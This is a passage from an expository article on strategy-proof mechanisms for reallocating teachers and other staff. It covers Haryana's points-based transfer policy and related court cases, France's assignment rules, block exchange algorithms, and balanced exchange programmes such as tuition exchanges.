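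Mishra and colleagues explain that teachers don't fit this model, because they have their own preferences and cannot split their time between schools. In the egalitarian transfer, only the institutions make reports, so nurses have no say in where their hours go.

An authority could still use the idea by choosing the transfer that makes arrivals, rather than remaining shortages, as numerous and as even as possible, with a fixed order of assignments to break ties. Teachers would have no reason to give false lists, because their lists would not affect how the authority ranks the transfers. Shortage schools would have no reason to exaggerate their shortages either, because if a school gets fewer teachers than it lacks, its stated shortage isn't limiting how many it gets.

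### Groups of institutions

Hospitals in the same network may know each other well enough to coordinate their reports. Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2011), in *Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems*, proved that under the egalitarian mechanism, no group can misreport its ideal amounts in a way that helps one member and harms none of the others.

A participant that gets less than it wants can report any ideal amount above what it gets without affecting anyone. For example, A would still send four hours if it claimed to want to send five or 50. It can change the result only by claiming to want to send less than four, and then it sends less. A group of such participants can change the result only if at least one of them ends up worse off.

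Links are easier to exploit. If C hides its link to Y, all six of its hours go to Z. C still sends what it wants, Z's allocation doubles and Y gets nothing. Chandramouli and Sethuraman prove that no group of only suppliers or only demanders can gain by misreporting links and ideal amounts together, so this kind of manipulation requires participants from both sides. They also cite an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin in which a group drawn from both sides misreports its links and every member strictly gains.

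The result for links depends on trade being voluntary. Chandramouli and Sethuraman also consider a version in which the demanders must get exactly what they ask for, so some suppliers may have to send more than they want. A supplier who would like to send one unit may then have to send two because she has links to two demanders. If she hides one link, she sends only one. A system that can compel people to fill posts creates a similar incentive, since anyone who admits she could do a job may have to do it.

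### Whole units again

A rule can be strategy-proof and efficient even when units cannot be divided, but it cannot then guarantee equal treatment. Szwagrzak describes a family of rules, called adjustment mechanisms, that are strategy-proof and efficient on any two-sided network, whether or not the units are divisible. In this model, the links are public and participants report only their preferences over amounts.

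An adjustment mechanism starts from an initial allocation and redistributes what participants don't want. Suppose three wards start with three, two and two shifts but want one, four and five. The first ward gives up two shifts and the others get one more each, so the result is one, three and three. Each ward is at least as well off as before. Szwagrzak shows that any feasible allocation can serve as this kind of guarantee, so an authority could use an adjustment mechanism to protect a status quo.

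If the first ward wants two shifts and the others want five each, only one shift becomes free. The mechanism must give it to one of the other two wards, although their claims are identical. An authority that wants to treat them equally can toss a coin. Chandramouli and Sethuraman's note describes a probabilistic uniform rule, which they credit to Klaus and colleagues. With nine indivisible units and ideal amounts of two, five and nine, the ceiling would be 3½. The first participant gets two units, the other two get three each, and a coin toss between those two decides who gets the last unit.

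*Network Resource Allocation Under Fairness Constraints* (Chandramouli, 2014) extends the group results to indivisible goods in two-sided networks. But if any participant can trade with any other, no efficient mechanism for indivisible goods is strategy-proof. When three hospitals can each swap one nurse, but only in pairs, one is always left out. If that hospital claims to want two swaps, the only efficient outcome is for it to swap one nurse with each of the others. It gains from the lie if it prefers two swaps to none.

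## Teacher redeployment in Haryana

Teachers can safely report truthfully in the transfer model partly because they can always stay where they are. Haryana, the northern Indian state whose policies inspired the model, does not give that right to teachers whose posts are surplus. It has moved teachers through an online points system since 2016, and replaced the policy behind that system in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

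Before 2016, officials arranged transfers by hand. *The Teachers’ Transfer Policy, Haryana (2016)*, by Sharan, Jain and colleagues (2022), describes the rules then in force. A teacher could apply to move after three years and could name only three districts. The rules gave no explicit criteria for choosing between applicants. They also allowed transfers at any time on "administrative grounds", which included a complaint from a legislator or a village head.

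### Who has to move

The Haryana School Education Department's *Teacher Transfer Policy, 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the current approach. The department first counts the pupils at each school on a fixed date and works out how many teaching posts the school needs, a step it calls rationalisation. If a school has more teachers than posts, those who have been there longest become surplus. If two teachers have been there equally long, the one with fewer merit points becomes surplus, and if their points are also equal, the younger one does. West Bengal, by contrast, usually moves the youngest teacher first.

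Teachers must take part in the transfer drive if they are surplus, have spent five years at one school or 15 years in one block (an administrative area within a district), or have joined or been promoted since the last drive. Other teachers may volunteer after a year. Teachers who are close to retirement, have certain serious illnesses or are widows with young children may choose whether to take part, unless their school has no one else to declare surplus.

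Haryana's policy differs from the model in two ways. It decides who leaves a surplus school by length of service, not by willingness. The department declares the longest-serving teacher surplus even if that teacher wants to stay and a newer colleague wants to go. The five-year rule also takes teachers out of schools that already have a shortage, which never happens in the model.

A separate, voluntary scheme is closer to the model. The Haryana School Education Department's *Cadre Change Policy for District Cadre Teachers, 2025* (2026) lets primary teachers change districts, but nobody may leave a district that has less than 95% of the teachers it needs. The model protects surplus schools with a similar limit on departures.

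### Which vacancies open

The department holds back, or "blocks", some vacancies so that the number on offer roughly matches the number of teachers taking part. It therefore decides where the shortages will remain before any teacher states a choice.

According to Haryana Newswire (2016), the 2016 policy's standard for this decision was that the department had to keep the percentage of unfilled posts proportionate across schools. Mishra and colleagues describe their objective as broadly consistent with Haryana's policies, but they count the number of missing teachers rather than the percentage of unfilled posts. The 2025 policy refers only to "administrative requirements and efficiency", which gives officials much more freedom.

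Blocking posts and compelling people to fill the others can spread shortages more evenly than any voluntary transfer. Suppose a remote school lacks four teachers and a town school lacks two, and two surplus teachers are willing to move to the town school but not to the remote one. The best voluntary transfer leaves the remote school four teachers short and the town school fully staffed. If the department instead blocks both town posts, opens two at the remote school and compels the teachers to fill them, each school is two teachers short.

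### Points for age and hardship

When several teachers want the same post, the one with the most merit points gets it. The weights have changed over time:

| Policy | Age | Experience | Special factors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of April 2016 | 58 | – | 20 | 78 |
| 2016 policy, as amended | 60 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 2025 policy | 60 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 2026 policy | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

The draft figures come from Business Standard's *Haryana Cabinet approves draft teachers transfer policy*. Under the 2025 policy, a teacher gets one point for each year of age, and the special factors include sex, disability, illness and widowhood. Every woman gets ten extra points, so a woman of 40 comes ahead of a man of 49 who has no special factors.

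The state cut the weight of age after criticism from the Punjab and Haryana High Court, according to Babushahi's *Haryana cabinet approves model online transfer policy 2026 and teachers transfer policy* (2026). King Stubb & Kasiva's *Transfer policy based on just and fair classification such as age factor* describes a case filed in 2023 in which the same court had upheld a policy for other state employees that also gave 60 marks for age.

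The new points for experience have also led to a dispute. Jagran's *No changes to Haryana teacher transfer policy* (2026) reports that the director of secondary education rejected all objections to the policy in September 2026. Years spent as a primary teacher will not count for teachers who now teach older pupils.

### Stating choices

The 2023 policy asked teachers to choose an area before they chose a school. Careers360's *Haryana cabinet approves Teacher Transfer Policy 2023* (2023) reports that teachers in the statewide service had to name at least ten blocks. The timetable in the Haryana School Education Department's *General Notice* (2023) gave teachers three days to choose blocks, and those who got none had two more days to try again. The department published the vacancies and asked teachers to choose schools only after that.

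This procedure was not strategy-proof if teachers then had to choose a school within the block they had won. Suppose the north block has two vacancies, one at a school near Farah's home and one at a remote school. The south block has one vacancy, at a school she likes less than the near one but more than the remote one. A teacher with more points than Farah is going to the north block and will choose before her. She should ask for the south block if he wants the near school, and for the north block if he wants the remote one. She has to guess which he wants, because no ranking of the blocks is best in both cases.

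The 2025 policy removed this problem by letting teachers choose any school in the state directly, as The Tribune's *How new teacher transfer policy will bring transparency in regime* explains. Regular teachers submit preferences in the first round, and those who don't get a post choose again from the remaining posts in the second. Guest teachers, who work on temporary terms, choose in the third. In the fourth, a computer randomly assigns everyone still without a post to a remaining vacancy, under what the policy calls the "anywhere" category.

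If a regular teacher can list every open post, she does best to rank them honestly in the first round. Teachers with more points choose before her regardless of what she reports, and every post available in the second round was also available to her in the first. This is the familiar procedure of letting people choose in turn and, unlike the transfer model, it does not assume that teachers are indifferent among the schools they accept.

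Because surplus teachers have to move, even an honest ranking does not show which schools they would accept voluntarily, so the department could not use it to calculate a voluntary transfer. The policy advises teachers to list as many schools as they can to avoid the "anywhere" category. A surplus teacher who would rather stay than move to any school on the list should still rank all of them, because the alternative is a random posting.

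Haryana escapes the conflict between strategy-proofness and filling the most posts only by filling posts that nobody finds acceptable.

Volunteering is also risky. Suppose Gita has spent two years at a school she likes and would leave it only for one closer to home. If she volunteers, the department lists her current post as vacant. Teachers with more points may take both that post and the one she wanted, and she could end up in the random draw. Some teachers who would gladly move will therefore stay out of the drive, and the department won't learn which moves they would have accepted.

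Teachers who refuse their new posts lose their salary and face disciplinary action. They can complain about a transfer only after they have started at the new school. The policy also allows the chief minister to transfer any teacher or exempt her from transfer, regardless of her points.

Haryana pays teachers to accept some unpopular posts. Regular teachers from elsewhere who choose to work in Nuh district or two other areas get an extra 10% of their basic pay and cost-of-living allowance, and guest teachers get 10,000 rupees a month.

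### What researchers found

Sharan and colleagues used mixed methods to study teachers' views of the 2016 policy. Teachers were highly satisfied with it overall, but satisfaction varied with their age and their preferences over postings. The policy had only a marginal effect on their job satisfaction. The differences by age are unsurprising, because age provides up to three-quarters of the points and older teachers therefore get the first choice of schools.

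Teachers could be highly satisfied with the policy even if it distributed them poorly, because a policy that let senior teachers crowd into convenient schools might please many of them. Satisfaction also has to be judged against the previous system. Sharan and colleagues describe transfers before 2016 as "mired in political hurdles and corruption", so teachers may have welcomed published rules even if they disliked the schools they were assigned.

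*Redistributing Teachers Using Local Transfers*, a 2018 article by Agarwal, Kayina, Mukhopadhyay and Reddy, examined transfers in Haryana that moved teachers no further than a set distance from their current schools. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, it found that even these local moves reduced shortages significantly.

The transfer model can easily include a distance limit. The office can define each teacher's acceptable set as all the schools with a shortage within, say, ten kilometres, and then find the dominant transfer without asking anyone for a list. But teachers may not want to move even a short distance. Court Kutchehry's *Upender Kumar and Others Vs State of Haryana and Others* concerns another challenge by teachers, this one to an earlier Haryana policy that sent surplus teachers to the nearest school in the district with a vacancy, or to one in the next district if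 there was none.

### Disputes over compulsory moves

In *Asish Bala vs State Of Haryana And Another* (2022), the Punjab and Haryana High Court decided nine petitions from teachers and principals whom the department had ordered to join a transfer drive. They objected that they had not spent five years in their posts. The department replied that officials had placed them there manually, outside the online system, and that anyone with such a posting had to take part in the next drive.

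The court declined to interfere, holding that an employee has no vested right to a particular posting or to remain in one. Individual rationality for teachers is therefore not a legal requirement in Haryana. The state could adopt it, but would give up a power that the courts have repeatedly confirmed.

The case also revealed a way to manipulate the system without submitting a false list. According to the state's lawyer, some employees used the grievance procedure to get a manual posting shortly before a drive, and so avoided taking part. The department prevented this by requiring people with such postings to join the next drive. A proof that participants cannot gain by submitting a false list would not have ruled out this manipulation, because it takes the set of participants as given.

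Some of the petitions describe problems with compulsory transfers. One Hindi lecturer said that the department had posted her to three districts between 22 August and 18 September 2019. Another arrived at his new school and found no vacancy for a Hindi teacher. The department's records had listed an English lecturer there under the wrong subject, and the department had to move the Hindi lecturer again.

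That mistake is relevant to the assumption that surpluses and shortages are public knowledge. Haryana publishes its lists of surplus teachers and vacant posts, but the lists can be wrong. The 2025 policy set aside 30 days for checking records and hearing objections, and anyone who supplies false information can be posted anywhere in the state.

Teachers have also gone to court over their points. In *Pushpa Bai v. State of Haryana* (2017), a teacher asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court for extra points because her daughter had epilepsy and a severe intellectual disability. She won, although neither condition was on the official list of illnesses. The list included epilepsy by 2025.

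Frequent policy changes have also caused delays. When the cabinet approved the 2026 policy in June, it cancelled any drives already under way. Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा के शिक्षकों के लिए बड़ी खबर* (2026) reported a plan to complete a new drive in about 75 days and have teachers in their new schools by October. A month later, Punjab Kesari's *Teacher Transfer Policy 2026* (2026) reported that the department had moved record checks from 1–31 August to 11 August–9 September.

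### Moves between surplus schools

The basic transfer model lets teachers move only from surplus schools to shortage schools. Haryana's drives are less restrictive, and Mishra and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of their model. Their example has four teachers:

| School | Staffing | Teachers who might move |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Surplus of 1 | t1 and t2, who both accept only d2 |
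| s2 | Surplus of 2 | t3, who accepts only s1, and t4, who accepts only d1 |
| d1 | Shortage of 5 | – |
| d2 | Shortage of 2 | – |

In the basic model, t4 moves to d1 and either t1 or t2 moves to d2, which leaves shortages of 4 and 1. School s1 cannot release both of its teachers. In the extended model, t3 moves to s1 and takes the place of one of them, so t1 and t2 can both go to d2. The shortages are then 4 and 0. (Mishra and colleagues give them as 3 and 1, but t4 is the only teacher who accepts d1, so its shortage cannot fall below four.)

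The flow network needs only one new kind of link, from a teacher to each surplus school she accepts. In the example, t3 gets a link to s1. The source still sends at most one unit of flow into s1, but t3's arrival can add a second, so two teachers can leave. In general, a school's departures can exceed its arrivals by no more than its surplus.

The flow into each surplus school must equal the flow out, so a teacher can move there only if another leaves, and no surplus grows. Schools that are exactly on target can take part on the same terms. They have no one to spare, but they can release a teacher whenever another arrives.

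Megiddo's condition for achievable shortages still holds in this network, so a dominant transfer exists and the same two-stage algorithm finds it. The proof of strategy-proofness also still works, provided the fixed tie-breaking order covers the new moves. However, teachers at shortage schools still cannot leave, even if someone is ready to replace them. The extension therefore covers only some of the moves that Haryana's five-year rule produces.

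### Teachers with several subjects

A school can have enough teachers in total but nobody to teach physics, so Haryana divides its teachers into categories. The 2025 policy lists 40 categories for most of the state, including separate ones for senior-class physics, chemistry and mathematics teachers. If every teacher belongs to only one category, an office can treat each category as a separate transfer problem.

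The categories sometimes overlap. For example, after the department fills the headships of separate middle schools, the remaining elementary headmasters compete for ordinary teaching posts in their own subjects. Solving the problems one at a time could then waste a teacher qualified for more than one kind of post.

Mishra and colleagues' second extension handles teachers qualified in more than one subject by splitting each school into one node per subject. A teacher leaves from the node for the subject she teaches now. If she is qualified in both chemistry and physics, she has links to the nodes for both subjects at each acceptable school that lacks teachers in them.

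Suppose a school can release two chemistry teachers, Ila and Jaya, and only Ila can also teach physics. Both would accept a move to another school, which needs one chemistry teacher and two physics teachers. If the office fills the chemistry post first and picks Ila, Jaya has no post to move to and both physics posts stay empty. The combined network assigns Jaya to chemistry and Ila to physics, leaving only one physics post empty.

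The extension assumes that each teacher teaches only one subject at her school, which is unrealistic in small schools where one person teaches several. It also assumes that schools already use their own staff sensibly, so that a teacher qualified in both subjects teaches physics if that is what her school lacks. Otherwise, changing the timetable might remove a shortage without moving anyone.

The shortage vector in this extension has a separate entry for every subject at every school, so the criterion does not distinguish one school that lacks both a chemistry and a physics teacher from two schools that each lack one of them. An authority that cares about the total burden on each school would need another way to choose between these outcomes.

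## Exchanges that leave neither side worse off

Haryana can send a surplus teacher to a post she doesn't want, whereas a tenured teacher in France who asks for a transfer keeps her present post unless she gets one she prefers. French teachers also rank places from best to worst instead of only saying which ones they accept, and a points system ranks the teachers for each place. An office can therefore try to protect both sides by moving a teacher only to a place she prefers and replacing her only with someone who has higher priority than she does at the place she leaves.

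### How France assigns teachers

The education ministry divides the country into 31 regions, called *académies*, and assigns teachers in two phases, according to a 2018 draft of *The Design of Teacher Assignment* by Combe, Tercieux and Terrier. In the first phase, newly tenured teachers and those who want to change region rank the regions. In the second, teachers within each region rank its schools. Teachers' priority depends on a score, which includes points for living apart from a spouse, disability, holding a post in a disadvantaged or violent school, and seniority. In 2013, about 25,000 teachers took part in the first phase and 65,000 in the second, and the ministry treated each of 107 subjects as a separate market.

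Ordinary deferred acceptance (DA) could push a teacher out of her own post if people with more points applied for it. Combe and colleagues calculated that it would have sent at least 1,325 of the 10,579 teachers in their data to regions they liked less than their own. The ministry avoids this by moving each teacher to the top of the priority list where she already works, leaving the rest of the list unchanged, before it runs DA. Nobody can then displace her from her post, so she can always return to it.

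This adjustment doesn't depend on what teachers report, so they still lose nothing by ranking schools truthfully in the first phase. In the second phase, the ministry limits how many schools a teacher may list, so she may have reason to leave out one she is unlikely to get.

### A swap that the rule blocks

Asha, Bala and Chitra, who hold posts a, b and c, can show what goes wrong. Asha ranks the posts b, a, c, while Bala and Chitra both rank them a, b, c. Suppose that the points system gives the original priority orders below:

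| Post | Original priority order | Order after the French adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chitra, Bala, Asha | Asha, Chitra, Bala |
| b | Asha, Chitra, Bala | Bala, Asha, Chitra |
| c | Chitra, Asha, Bala | Chitra, Asha, Bala |

Under the adjusted orders, DA earlier left all three women where they started. Chitra gained nothing by applying to a, but her application displaced Bala and stopped her from swapping with the third woman.

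Under the original orders, Bala comes before Asha for post a, and Asha comes before Bala for post b. The swap would therefore give each post a holder with higher priority, and both teachers would prefer it. At the status quo, Asha has justified envy over post b, Bala over post a, and Chitra over both. After the swap, only Chitra's envy over post a would remain.

Chitra might still object to the swap. She can accept that Asha has a right to keep post a, but Bala has no such right and has lower priority for the post than Chitra does. Combe and colleagues acknowledge that the French rule is the fairest possible under a weaker definition of justified envy, which earlier researchers had proposed because full fairness conflicts with the right to stay. But blocking the swap does not help Chitra, because she could move to a only if someone else took c, which both of the others like least.

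A single teacher can block every move in a system of any size. Suppose each school has one teacher, and one of these teachers has the highest original priority at every school but works at the school that everyone ranks last. Nobody will replace her, so she cannot leave. By the end of the procedure, every other school must have rejected her. Only a school's own teacher can come ahead of her there, so every school must have kept its own teacher.

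This is an extreme case, but Combe and colleagues find a similar effect in large random markets. Suppose half the posts are good and half are bad, everyone prefers any good post to any bad one, and priorities are random. As the market grows, the average share of teachers in good posts who cannot move under the French rule is at least 1/e, or about 37%. Vacancies weaken the effect, but it remained in simulations where teachers wanted the same schools, because vacancies at those schools soon filled.

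### Two-sided maximal assignments

To avoid blocking useful swaps, Combe and colleagues treat the priority orders as the schools' own preferences. They list a school's staff before and after a change, each from highest to lowest priority. The new staff is at least as good if each person on the new list has at least as high a priority as the person in the same place on the old list. For example, a school that employs the teachers it ranks second and fourth gains by replacing them with the first and third. Replacing them with the first and fifth is not an improvement, because the fifth ranks below the fourth.

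An assignment is two-sided maximal if, with schools judged in this way, it is individually rational and Pareto efficient for teachers and schools together.

A change that leaves every teacher and school at least as well off never creates new justified envy. Suppose that after the change, a teacher prefers another school to her own and has higher priority there than one of its teachers. She was no better off before the change, so she preferred that school then too. The school's lowest-priority teacher before the change had no higher priority than its lowest-priority teacher has now, so the envious teacher already outranked someone there.

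Calling a school "better off" in this sense assumes that teachers with more points are better for the school. A teacher gets points for living apart from her spouse, so a school counts as gaining when it replaces a colleague with someone whose family lives nearby. Reuniting a family may be a good reason to move a teacher, but it does not show that the pupils have a better one. Combe and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the points reflect the administration's social objectives, which include not sending novices to disadvantaged pupils.

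The block exchange algorithm finds two-sided maximal assignments by carrying out one exchange at a time:

1. Draw an arrow from each teacher to every person whose post she prefers to her own and whom she outranks at that school.
2. If some arrows form a cycle, give each teacher in it the post of the person her arrow points to.
3. Redraw the arrows and repeat until there are no cycles left.

In the example, Asha and Bala point to each other. Chitra points to both of them, but nobody points to her. The algorithm therefore swaps Asha and Bala and stops.

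The algorithm always produces a two-sided maximal assignment, and it can produce any such assignment, depending on which cycles are chosen. When cycles overlap, the office must decide which one to carry out, and a poor method of choosing can reward false lists.

### The teacher-optimal version

Kavya, Lata and Mina work at schools k, l and m, and each of them has the lowest priority at her own school:

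| Teacher | Present school | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kavya | k | l, m, k |
| Lata | l | k, l, m |
| Mina | m | l, m, k |

Kavya and Lata could swap, or all three could rotate, with Kavya going to m, Mina to l and Lata to k. Both outcomes are two-sided maximal. If the office chooses the rotation because it moves more people, Kavya gets her second choice. But she could claim that l is the only school she prefers to her own. The rotation would then be impossible, and the swap would give her l.

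Combe and colleagues' teacher-optimal block exchange prevents this by giving each teacher only one arrow:

1. For each teacher, find the schools where she outranks someone who has not yet traded, and add her own school. Of these, she points to the school she likes best.
2. If she outranks several people there, an order that the office fixed in advance determines which of them she points to.
3. Carry out every cycle. The teachers in these cycles keep their new posts and take no further part.
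4. Repeat with the remaining teachers until everyone has a final post.

Kavya points to Lata, and Lata points back, so they swap. Mina stays at m, because nobody wants to replace her.

This version is strategy-proof for the same reason that top trading cycles (TTC) is. Each teacher tries for the best school her priorities allow, and she cannot break up a cycle that she is not part of.

### When the rule is unique

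If every school has exactly one post, every post is filled, and every teacher has a post, the teacher-optimal version is the only strategy-proof rule that always produces a two-sided maximal assignment.

Suppose Kavya falsely says that l is the only school she would move to. The swap with Lata is then the only possible improvement, so any two-sided maximal rule must carry it out. If the rule chose the rotation when she told the truth, she would gain by lying. A strategy-proof rule must therefore choose the swap when she tells the truth.

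The same argument works for any first-round cycle. Suppose each teacher in the cycle ranks her present post immediately after the school she points to. She cannot get a school she ranks higher, because her arrival would leave that school worse off than under the status quo. So she either gets the school she points to or stays. If one teacher stays, the person who was due to take her post must stay too, and so on round the cycle. Then they all stay even though an exchange would help them all, which is impossible under a two-sided maximal rule. So they must all trade. If the teachers now restore their true lists one at a time, each must still get the same school, or she would do better to keep the shortened list. Once these trades are certain, the same argument applies to the next round.

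Zhang (2021), in *Strategy-proof allocation with outside option*, shows that several other uniqueness theorems in matching theory depend on the same step. Under a strategy-proof rule, a person who raises her outside option in her ranking to just below a given outcome cannot change her chance of getting that outcome or a better one. In teacher assignment, the outside option is the teacher's current post.

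The rule is not unique when schools have several teachers. An arriving teacher may outrank two members of staff, and her own list cannot determine which of them she should replace. Suppose that everyone at the North and South schools below wants to work at the other one:

| School | Present staff | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| North | Nalini, Nisha | Sara, Nalini, Sunita, Nisha |
| South | Sara, Sunita | Nalini, Nisha, Sara, Sunita |

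If the office's fixed order puts Nalini before Nisha and Sara before Sunita, Nalini and Sara swap first, and then Nisha and Sunita do the same. All four get what they want. If the order puts Nisha before Nalini instead, Sara swaps with Nisha. Sunita cannot then replace Nalini, because Nalini has higher priority at North, so Nalini and Sunita have to stay. Both versions are strategy-proof and two-sided maximal. (The 2018 draft states that both schools prefer the second outcome. In fact only North does. South gets its two highest-priority teachers in the first outcome and only one of them in the second.)

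Combe and colleagues prove that the best fixed order for teachers is the one that follows each school's priorities, as in the first case. It is the only fixed order for which no rule that protects both teachers and schools can make some teachers better off without making others worse off.

They also describe all the strategy-proof, two-sided maximal rules for schools with several posts, but only for the case where each teacher prefers at most one school to her own. Each of these rules is a version of the teacher-optimal procedure, and the versions differ only in how they choose between overlapping cycles. Most of the French teachers in their data ranked only one region above their own, so this condition nearly holds in the first phase in France.

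Strategy-proofness may leave schools with worse teachers than they could otherwise have. Suppose that each school in a large random market values every teacher at a random number between 0 and 1. The initial teachers have an average value of 0.5. The teacher-optimal version raises this to 0.75, since it guarantees each school only that its new teacher will be better than its old one. A different set of exchanges would bring the average close to 1 while also giving teachers nearly the best posts possible, but nobody has found a strategy-proof way to do this.

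An office could drop the protection for schools and require only that exchanges help teachers and create no new justified envy. This allows more exchanges, but Combe and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among them is strategy-proof. Whether one teacher may replace another can then depend on who else claims to want the school, so a teacher's stated preferences can affect other people's exchanges. TTC avoids this problem because it doesn't rule out new justified envy, which it created for Chitra under the adjusted priority orders.

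### The French evidence

Combe, Tercieux and Terrier (2022) estimated teachers' preferences from French applications and simulated the alternative rules. They found that more than three times as many teachers would move under their mechanism as under the French rule. In their 2018 draft, they instead treated the reported rankings as true preferences and found that the number of teachers moving would more than double.

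Teachers' rankings may be incomplete even though truthful ranking is safe in the first phase, because a teacher who has no chance of getting into a region loses nothing by leaving it off her list. A new rule might make that region reachable, and a simulation based on her old list would not include the move. This could explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

The draft's data cover 10,579 teachers in 49 subjects. To match their theory, Combe and colleagues removed newly tenured teachers and vacant posts, so a teacher could move only by exchange. They simulated the first phase of the 2013 assignment, in which teachers change regions:

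| Measure | Result in the 2018 draft |
|---|---|
| Subjects in which the French outcome was not two-sided maximal | 30 of 49, with 95.9% of the teachers |
| Teachers who move | More than twice as many as under the French rule |
| Most teachers that any rule could move without forcing anyone | 2,257, or 21% |
| Rank of the regions that teachers get | Better overall than under the French rule |
| Teachers with no justified envy | 49% more than under the French rule |

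For any position on teachers' lists, at least as many teachers get a region ranked that high or higher under block exchanges as under the French rule, and for some positions more do. The strategy-proof versions achieved almost the same results as the other block exchanges, so the theoretical loss from strategy-proofness hardly appeared in the data.

These figures imply that the French rule moved fewer than 1,130 people, or about one teacher in nine, since even the alternative rules could not move more than 2,257. Most of the other teachers could not have moved under any rule that guaranteed everyone the right to stay, because too few people wanted to go to the regions these teachers hoped to leave.

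The actual French system also has vacancies, which many teachers can fill without an exchange. In 2013, 40.9% of the 17,000 tenured teachers who asked for a new assignment got one. *Améliorer la mobilité des enseignants sans pénaliser les académies les moins attractives* (Terrier, Combe and Tercieux, 2019) gives a more practical estimate. It proposes a procedure that takes account of the least attractive regions, and estimates that moves by tenured teachers would increase by more than 30%, which is a large gain but much smaller than a doubling or tripling.

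The problem has persisted. Le Monde's *Réformer le système de mutation des enseignants améliorerait l'école* (2025) reports that the satisfaction rate for secondary teachers is 41.4% and that the ministry regularly says it is studying a reform.

### Receiving as many people as you send

In some exchanges, separate organisations each want to receive as many people as they send. *Two-Sided Matching via Balanced Exchange* (Dur and Ünver, 2019) studies two examples. In a tuition exchange, a college employee's child can attend another college for free. In a temporary worker exchange, teachers or doctors swap jobs, usually for a year.

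Colleges need to send and receive similar numbers of students because no money changes hands. Five American colleges started a tuition exchange in 1982 but had no way to limit how many students each could send. The exchange became so unbalanced that its members agreed to dissolve it. A larger programme, The Tuition Exchange, may suspend a college that sends more students than it receives. Many colleges therefore sponsor fewer students than are eligible, which reduces the number of possible exchanges.

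Dur and Ünver's solution is a version of TTC in which the institutions also point. Each institution has a limit on how many people it will admit and a limit on how many it will sponsor. It also has an internal priority order for its own people, usually based on seniority. For a worker exchange, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Each person points to her favourite institution among those that are still available and find her acceptable. If she prefers her present job, she points to her own institution.
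2. Each institution points to the person with the highest internal priority among its own people who are still waiting.
3. At least one cycle forms. Everyone in it goes to the institution she points to, and each institution in it uses up one admission and one sponsorship.
4. An institution leaves when it reaches either limit. The others continue until everyone has a result.

Each institution in a cycle sends one person and receives one, so the numbers always balance.

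Dur and Ünver prove that this two-sided TTC is the only rule with all four of the following properties:

- It is strategy-proof for the people who might move.
- It matches people only with institutions that they find acceptable and that find them acceptable.
- It is balanced-efficient, which means Pareto efficient among balanced assignments, counting both people and institutions.
- It respects internal priorities. If an institution sponsors more people, those it already sponsored do not get worse places.

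The theorem assumes that an institution always prefers a better group of arrivals, equal in number to the people it sends, to a worse group that is no larger than the number it sends. The proof uses the same device as Kavya's false list. Dur and Ünver suppose that a different rule has all four properties, and find a group of people who would trade under two-sided TTC but get nothing under the other rule once they shorten their lists. Letting them trade would keep the numbers balanced and make someone better off without harming anyone, so the other rule cannot be balanced-efficient.

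Two-sided TTC does not always arrange the largest possible number of exchanges. In the example with Kavya, Lata and Mina, it chooses the swap instead of the rotation, so two people move rather than three. Dur and Ünver prove that people can sometimes gain by misreporting, as Kavya could, under any balanced rule that respects everyone's right to refuse, never places fewer people than two-sided TTC, and places more whenever possible.

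Dur and Ünver show that colleges can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any balanced-efficient rule that respects the right to refuse. Under two-sided TTC, a college can gain only by declaring an acceptable student unacceptable, which is hard to do if it has already admitted her through its normal procedure. If colleges start out willing to sponsor all their eligible students, they cannot gain by sponsoring fewer or by offering fewer places, so the rule removes the main reason they are now cautious. In temporary worker exchanges, firms are more likely to care about how many acceptable workers they get than about who those workers are. Under that assumption, two-sided TTC is strategy-proof for the firms too.

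France runs a simple exchange of this kind for teachers between *départements*, the subdivisions of its regions. According to an official answer published by the French National Assembly, a teacher in Paris can move to the Rhône if a teacher there wants to move to Paris, and longer chains are also possible. These exchanges don't use points, and they moved about 1,000 teachers in 2019.

### Protecting the quality of staff

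Two-sided TTC protects institutions less strictly than block exchange. It requires each person who arrives to be acceptable, but does not compare that person with the one who leaves. At North and South, all four teachers could therefore move whether North's internal order started with Nalini or with Nisha. Under block exchange, Sunita could not take Nalini's place because she had lower priority than Nalini.

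For a one-year exchange between similar schools, it may be enough that each school finds the incoming teacher acceptable. With permanent moves, though, a school that keeps replacing experienced teachers with acceptable novices can end up with very little experience among its staff. In the ten largest subjects in France, 53.2% of applicants had a priority between the highest and lowest of the teachers already in the region. Such an applicant would raise the level of priority by replacing some of those teachers and lower it by replacing others, and a list of acceptable people cannot distinguish the two cases.

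Combe and colleagues show that when institutions have several posts, no strategy-proof rule can be two-sided maximal and always respect internal priorities.

### Why exchange does not cure shortages

Like ordinary TTC, these rules hardly change how many people work at each place. Suppose two schools each need four teachers, but one has six and the other has two. A teacher at the larger school who wants to move to the smaller one can do so only if someone wants to move the other way, even though her move alone would reduce both the surplus and the shortage. Because the exchange leaves the shortage vector unchanged, a Lorenz comparison shows no improvement, however many teachers move to schools they prefer.

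Dur and Ünver's first result states this problem in general terms. They show that when exchanges must be balanced, it can be impossible both to respect everyone's right to refuse and to fill every place that a willing person could take to the institution's benefit.

A more flexible version of the rule lets each institution's balance vary between a lower and an upper limit that can change from year to year. This version remains strategy-proof for the people who move if someone other than the participants sets the limits. A staffing office could base the limits on each school's surplus or shortage, so that some teachers could move without being replaced. But the rule would still follow people's preferences within those limits, and it could send a willing teacher to a school with one vacancy when another school was five teachers short.

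In France, the ministry handles staffing numbers separately from exchanges. According to another official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry sets how many teachers each region can take in, based on its budget and the needs that local offices report. After the exchanges between *départements*, a further round of adjustments is meant to meet the remaining staffing needs.

More exchanges could still reduce shortages by keeping people in the profession. Combe and colleagues report that many French teachers who fail to get the region they want resign or ask for a year off. Some pupils then have no teacher, and regions have to hire untrained replacements at short notice. In France's least attractive schools, 30% of teachers have no teaching certificate, compared with 7.6% elsewhere. But the simulations compare assignments within a single year and do not measure how many resignations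 a better rule would prevent.

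## Improving the mix of staff across institutions

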